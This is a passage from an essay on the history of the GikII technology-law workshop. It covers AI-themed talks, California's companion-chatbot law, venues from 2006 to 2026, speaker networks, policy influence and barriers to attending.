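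California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The notice would not have helped Theodore, who knows from the start what Samantha is. Another provision is closer to his problem. It requires operators to remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. Speaking to Technologist in 2014, Bolander compared attachment to machines with addiction and suggested that people might need similar warnings.

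Samantha's departure is more like the RuneScape problem. A company that can withdraw its service at any time has the same sort of power over a user's companion as Jagex has over a player's gold, and losing a companion may upset the user much more than losing gold.

### After ChatGPT

The 2023 workshop in Utrecht was the first since OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its organisers made AI the theme. Gikii (2023) called it "Dancing with the AI Stars" and illustrated the call for papers with a picture of "CatGPT" at work. The call still suggested ten topics, including cats, and only one of them was AI and robotics.

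Several speakers that year addressed systems that the public was already using. Gikii (2023) lists a talk by Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos on using scenarios to identify the "reasonably foreseeable risks" of ChatGPT under the European AI Act. GikII speakers had been inventing scenarios since 2006, but these were meant for assessing risks under a particular statute. Colin Gavaghan asked whether laws requiring companies to disclose their use of human-like AI are the right response to it. His answer isn't on the programme, but the question applies directly to California's notice.

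In the 2024 call, the organisers described the big technology companies as turning to "automated fan-fiction production". In 2025, Kristofer Erickson, from the University of Glasgow, gave a talk called "A Stranger Things fan game powered by large language models". Carolin Kemper spoke on the pitfalls of AI-assisted programming, and Linnet Taylor and Tjaša Petročnik spoke on "pseudo-mental healthcare and pseudo-regulation: bots, risks and unfounded confidence". The 2025 programme has no abstracts, so readers can't tell from it what any of them argued or whether Erickson had made the game.

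The titles show a change of subject. People already use mental-health bots and programming assistants, so a speaker can examine a real product, its users and the law that applies to it. The standard of proof is also higher, because a speaker who criticises a real bot has to get the facts right, whereas Harbinja could invent Samantha's contract. The same programme still has talks on fiction, including *Moby-Dick*, Batman and the television series *Severance*.

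### Which scenarios came about

The talks that have aged best began with something that already existed. Players were already selling virtual space stations when Edwards spoke, and hobbyists were already flying drones when Urquhart spoke. The robot in the title of Edwards's talk was also real. It was an animatronic head in the likeness of the novelist Philip K. Dick, with all his novels in its memory and enough AI to answer questions. Edwards asked whether his estate had consented and who owned the rights. Those questions now apply to any chatbot that imitates a real writer.

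Neither virtual punishment nor the robot judge has come about. Anna Ronkainen discussed robot judges in 2014 and, according to Technologist, concluded that the "robotisation" of the law would not happen because the law is too nuanced for AI. She has been right so far, but her reason looks weaker now that language models can write competent legal analysis. A better reason for keeping human judges is that someone must be accountable for the decision.

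GikII papers that anticipated the legal answer are much harder to find. Edwards saw the conflict between players and game companies clearly, but her slides consist mostly of questions and don't mention the law of theft, through which the English courts first dealt with the matter. The Court of Appeal relied on two signs that a thing is property: people freely buy and sell it, and a dishonest person can deprive its owner of the benefit. This reasoning is quite close to "if value, then right", which Edwards distrusted. Her objection still has force outside the criminal law, because the court was deciding only what can be stolen, not what rights a player should have against everyone else.

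Urquhart came closest to an answer by suggesting that aviation licensing include a privacy assessment. The idea wasn't new, since the UK's data protection regulator had already published guidance on it. Since 2018, EU and UK data protection law has required organisations to assess the impact before starting high-risk processing of personal data, including large-scale monitoring of public places. Schafer, de Groot and Harbinja may also have proposed answers, but the surviving summaries don't include any.

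## Did GikII help to form a technology-law community?

Few GikII papers anticipated the law, but a workshop can also matter by bringing people together. GikII seems to have kept part of the British technology-law community in touch and later to have drawn in people from other countries. It did not create that community, which already had a textbook, a research centre and its own conferences in 2006. Most of the evidence comes from programmes, which show who spoke but not what they gained.

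### Where it has met

GikII held one main workshop a year from 2006 to 2025. Eleven had British hosts or venues, seven took place elsewhere in Europe and two were online.

| Year | Host or venue | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | University of Edinburgh | Edinburgh |
| 2007 | University College London | London |
| 2008 | Oxford Internet Institute | Oxford |
| 2009 | Host unconfirmed | Amsterdam (probable year) |
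| 2010 | John McIntyre Conference Centre | Edinburgh |
| 2011 | Host unconfirmed | Gothenburg (probable year) |
| 2012 | University of East Anglia (probable year) | Venue unconfirmed |
| 2013 | Bournemouth University | Bournemouth |
| 2014 | University of Sussex | Brighton |
| 2015 | HIIG | Berlin |
| 2016 | Notre Dame Law Center | London |
| 2017 | Mercure Wessex Hotel | Winchester |
| 2018 | University of Vienna (inferred year) | Vienna |
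| 2019 | Queen Mary University of London | London |
| 2020 | Co-organised from Maastricht University | Online |
| 2021 | Organisers' own event | Online |
| 2022 | University of Iceland | Reykjavík |
| 2023 | Utrecht University | Utrecht |
| 2024 | University College London | London |
| 2025 | University of Amsterdam | Amsterdam |

The organisers' numbering helps to date the workshops whose years are uncertain. They called the 2010 workshop the fifth, Bournemouth called its 2013 meeting the eighth, and Gikii numbers the 2019 workshop as the fourteenth, which fits one workshop a year. That leaves 2009, 2011 and 2012 for Amsterdam, Gothenburg and East Anglia, probably in that order. The Vienna announcement has no year, but the organisers posted it between the 2017 and 2019 announcements.

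Gikii also had two Australian offshoots, one in Sydney, apparently in 2009, and one at Adelaide Law School in 2016. The Adelaide event may have been more than an offshoot, since Gikii announced Adelaide and London as "two Gikii events in September".

GikII does not seem to have held a workshop in 2026, which would be the first gap in the series. Its twentieth anniversary was marked instead at TILTing Perspectives, a conference that the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) runs every two years in the Netherlands. The 18 June programme in TILTING (2026) lists a talk on "20 years of Gikii" by Edwards, Urquhart and Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University, and a separate session of three GikII papers. One of the three, whose full abstract is "No one yet", is about what information law should do when heptapods, the aliens in the film *Arrival*, turn up.

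Tilburg also held a GikII session in 2019, the day before its own conference in May, and the full workshop still met in London that September. The 2026 session is therefore not a sign that the workshop has ended, but it does not replace a full workshop.

### How moving around could build a community

Moving a workshop from place to place spreads the work among more people and makes it easy for different people to attend. Each new host finds a room, pays for lunch and tells colleagues and students about it. Regular speakers keep the single session, the short talks and the jokes going at each new venue.

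The Amsterdam meeting fits this description fairly well. A law centre at Maastricht University helped to fund it, and three of the talks had a speaker from Maastricht. The programme doesn't show whether the funding led to the speakers' involvement or resulted from it.

Better evidence comes from people who spoke at one workshop and later helped to run another:

| Person | Earlier part | Later part |
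|---|---|---|
| Andrea Matwyshyn | Spoke in 2007 and 2010 | Co-organised London 2016 |
| Dinusha Mendis | Spoke in 2010 | Co-chaired Bournemouth 2013 |
| Fernando Barrio | Attended in 2006, spoke in 2007 | Chaired a session in 2019 |
| Daithí Mac Síthigh | Spoke in 2007 and 2010 | Spoke in 2019, moderated in 2020 |
| Edina Harbinja | Spoke in 2014 | Moderated in 2020, co-edited *Future Law* |

Goanta is on neither the 2007 nor the 2010 programme, but by 2025 she belonged to the group that kept the series going. She was at Maastricht when she co-organised the first online workshop, according to Gikii. In 2023 she moderated a panel in Utrecht on researching platforms' terms of service, held on the morning the workshop began, with Edwards and Natali Helberger among the speakers. In 2025 she and Marijn Sax gave a talk in Amsterdam on the Romanian presidential elections.

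### Who came back

In its early years GikII had a stable core. Of the 24 people named as speakers in 2007, ten spoke again in Edinburgh in 2010: Edwards, Guadamuz, Schafer, Rauhofer, Matwyshyn, Mac Síthigh, Abbe Brown, Caroline Wilson, Wiebke Abel and Ray Corrigan. That is a high proportion for a small event with no travel money. There was also room for newcomers, as 19 of the 29 speakers named in the 2010 programme had not spoken in 2007.

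Nobody who spoke at GikII in 2007 or 2010 is listed as a speaker at the 2025 workshop in Amsterdam, not even the two founders. Either the community renewed itself, or its original members gradually left and a different group now uses the name.

Participation in the years in between suggests that the community renewed itself. Mac Síthigh and Barrio were still taking part in 2019, and Edwards and Guadamuz introduced the 2020 workshop. Andelka Phillips, who chaired a session in 2021, spoke in 2025, as did Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist who had spoken in London in 2016. The generations therefore overlapped, and newcomers could learn the workshop's customs from earlier participants.

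It is harder to show that GikII helped anyone's career. The 2007 programme lists two speakers, Faith Lawrence and Federica Casarosa, as PhD students, and neither appears in 2010. The most encouraging example is Urquhart, who gave his talk on hobby drones in 2012, wrote a chapter for *Future Law*, and is now a senior lecturer at Edinburgh and a co-editor with Edwards. GikII may have introduced him to useful people, but a good researcher in a growing field could have found a post without it.

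### How far it has moved from Edinburgh

Speakers' affiliations show a large shift between the second workshop, GikII in London, and the programme that Gikii published for 2025:

| Affiliation of speakers | Talks in 2007 | Talks in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 4 | 1 |
| Elsewhere in Britain | 8 | 7 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 11 |
| Germany | 0 | 6 |
| Another single country | 3 | 11 |
| More than one country | 0 | 3 |
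| Not given | 4 | 0 |

British talks fell from twelve to eight while the programme doubled in size, so their share dropped from nearly two thirds to about a fifth. Kimberley Paradis gave the only talk from Edinburgh in 2025, on language technology and inclusion.

The Amsterdam venue exaggerates the change, because Dutch speakers had the shortest journeys. But only one of the eleven all-Dutch talks had a speaker from the host university, the University of Amsterdam. The speakers for the other ten came from Maastricht, Tilburg, Nijmegen, Groningen, Rotterdam and Delft, which suggests GikII has a following across Dutch universities. Three of the four most recent in-person workshops have also been outside Britain.

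### Would they have met anyway?

The people at the first workshops had plenty of other chances to meet. BILETA, the British and Irish Law, Education and Technology Association, has held conferences since the 1980s. Edwards and Charlotte Waelde published their textbook *Law and the Internet* in 1997, a year before Edinburgh set up the SCRIPT Centre. Schafer's recollection that nobody saw themselves as an IT lawyer refers to that earlier period. Much of the community-building therefore happened before GikII.

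The 2007 programme supports the same conclusion. Seven of its 19 talks involved speakers from Edinburgh or Southampton, the universities where the two chairs worked, so the organisers were largely inviting people they already knew.

This explanation works less well for later years because it doesn't account for the Dutch and German speakers, who had no particular tie to Edinburgh. They probably know each other from their own conferences, such as TILTing, but at a large conference they may never hear one another speak. TILTing's programme has eight sessions running at once on the first morning, and the talk on GikII's anniversary ran at the same time as five other sessions. GikII runs only one session at a time, so its speakers can all hear one another.

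A good test would be to find collaborators who first met at GikII. *Future Law* is the clearest case of a publication that credits the workshop. It appeared in 2020, 13 years after the organisers announced that a "Geek law book" was in the works. Its three editors all had some connection with Edwards or Edinburgh outside the workshop, so the book is better evidence that GikII gave a network something to write about than that GikII created the network.

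The second edition of *Law, Policy and the Internet*, which Edwards, Goanta and Urquhart edited, is weaker evidence that GikII helped to form a community. In their abstract for Tilburg, the editors promise chapters from "a roster of Gikii luminaries". Edinburgh Law School's *Book Launch*, for an event on 10 December 2026, describes 14 chapters with contributors from Cambridge, UCL, Sussex, Essex, Leeds and Glasgow, among others, but doesn't mention GikII. The book continues the textbook series that began in 1997, so it would very likely exist without the workshop.

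The same abstract says that GikII, like the textbooks, has "shaped the field of IT law". American critics had argued that internet law was no more a real subject than "the law of the horse" (a collection of unrelated cases that happen to involve horses), and a textbook answered them by showing that there was enough to teach. It makes no comparably specific claim for GikII, and a founder of the workshop co-wrote the abstract.

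There is better evidence that other academics recognise the name. TILT's (2026) call for participation lists "Classic Gikii energy" as one of eleven themes, alongside privacy, platforms and cybersecurity, without explaining the phrase, so the organisers evidently expected readers to understand it. They have some connection to GikII, since Edwards sits on the editorial board of TechReg, the journal that carried the call, but they had no need to use the phrase if it meant nothing to their audience.

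Press coverage adds little. The fullest recent account is *Blur*, Wendy Grossman's netwars column on the 2025 workshop. Grossman, a journalist, gave two talks there with Crowcroft and published a version of one, which argues that retesting athletes' old samples cannot make a race fair afterwards, because runners choose their tactics to suit their opponents. Technologist's 2014 article is the main report by an outsider.

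### Did it affect AI policy?

Several GikII participants, including Edwards, have advised on the regulation of robots or AI, but this isn't evidence that GikII influenced their advice. Governments consult specialists because of their research and posts, which these people would have had without the workshop. No account of GikII traces a law or government policy on AI to one of its talks, and even the organisers' 2026 claim is about an academic field.

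Any influence would probably be indirect. The 2025 speakers were mostly academics, and the programme lists nobody as working for a regulator, a ministry or an AI company. An idea from a talk would have to reach those organisations through a paper or a consultation response, and few readers would know it came from GikII.

Some recent talks would still be useful to policymakers. Linnet Taylor and Tjaša Petročnik tested chatbots as therapists and, according to netwars, got confused and contradictory answers. When asked about regulation, a bot might say both that it was not a therapist and that a state authority had certified it. A regulator could repeat that test. Kimberly Breedon pointed out that governments talk about using AI against corruption but not about how it could assist corruption, for example by screening out disfavoured bidders for public contracts.

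One of the Tilburg papers compares the terms of service of popular Chinese AI companions with China's rules for such products. According to the abstract in TILTING, two of the apps each had more than four and a half million monthly users in December 2025. This kind of study could help improve a law, but there is no sign yet that it has.

### Who gets left out?

Entry is free, but a professor with a research budget can pay for travel and a hotel more easily than a student or independent writer can. The limit on numbers also favours people presenting papers. In 2010, GikII kept only "some limited spaces" for students and others who wanted to listen.

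Remote attendance helps with the cost. The workshop was online in 2020 and 2021, and Gikii offered both online and in-person registration for Iceland in 2022. The 2023 programme gave the time difference for central Australia. But numbers were still capped online, and the 2020 workshop "sold out" and had a waiting list. The 2021 organisers did more for people who missed it by posting the abstracts, the chat log and some slides and videos.

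GikII's reach is still uneven. The 2025 programme includes speakers from Brazil, Mexico, Canada and the United States, but none with an African affiliation, and the only Asian institutions are Israeli. This may be partly because of cost, and partly because news of a small workshop spreads mainly through people who have already attended.

The jokes can also put people off. The 2010 call relied on readers knowing Douglas Adams's Pan-Galactic Gargle Blaster and his view of deadlines, and a 2007 session was called "I Can Has Personal Data? Kthxbye", in the deliberately bad English of captioned cat pictures. Someone who gets these references may feel at home immediately, but a lawyer who grew up with other books, or who reads English as a third language, could reasonably conclude that the event isn't for them.

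The range of references has widened since then, which gives people who have never seen *Star Trek* a better chance of joining in. In 2025 speakers discussed the Chinese game *Genshin Impact*, the Japanese animation *Neon Genesis Evangelion* and *Kentukis*, a novel by the Argentine writer Samanta Schweblin.

The social events are harder to open to everyone. The 2010 workshop began with a film screening in an Edinburgh pub, and the 2015 workshop with drinks at a Berlin bar at 8 pm. These are good places to find a co-author, but they suit people who can stay out late and are comfortable around alcohol. People who join by video can hear every talk but may miss the conversation afterwards.
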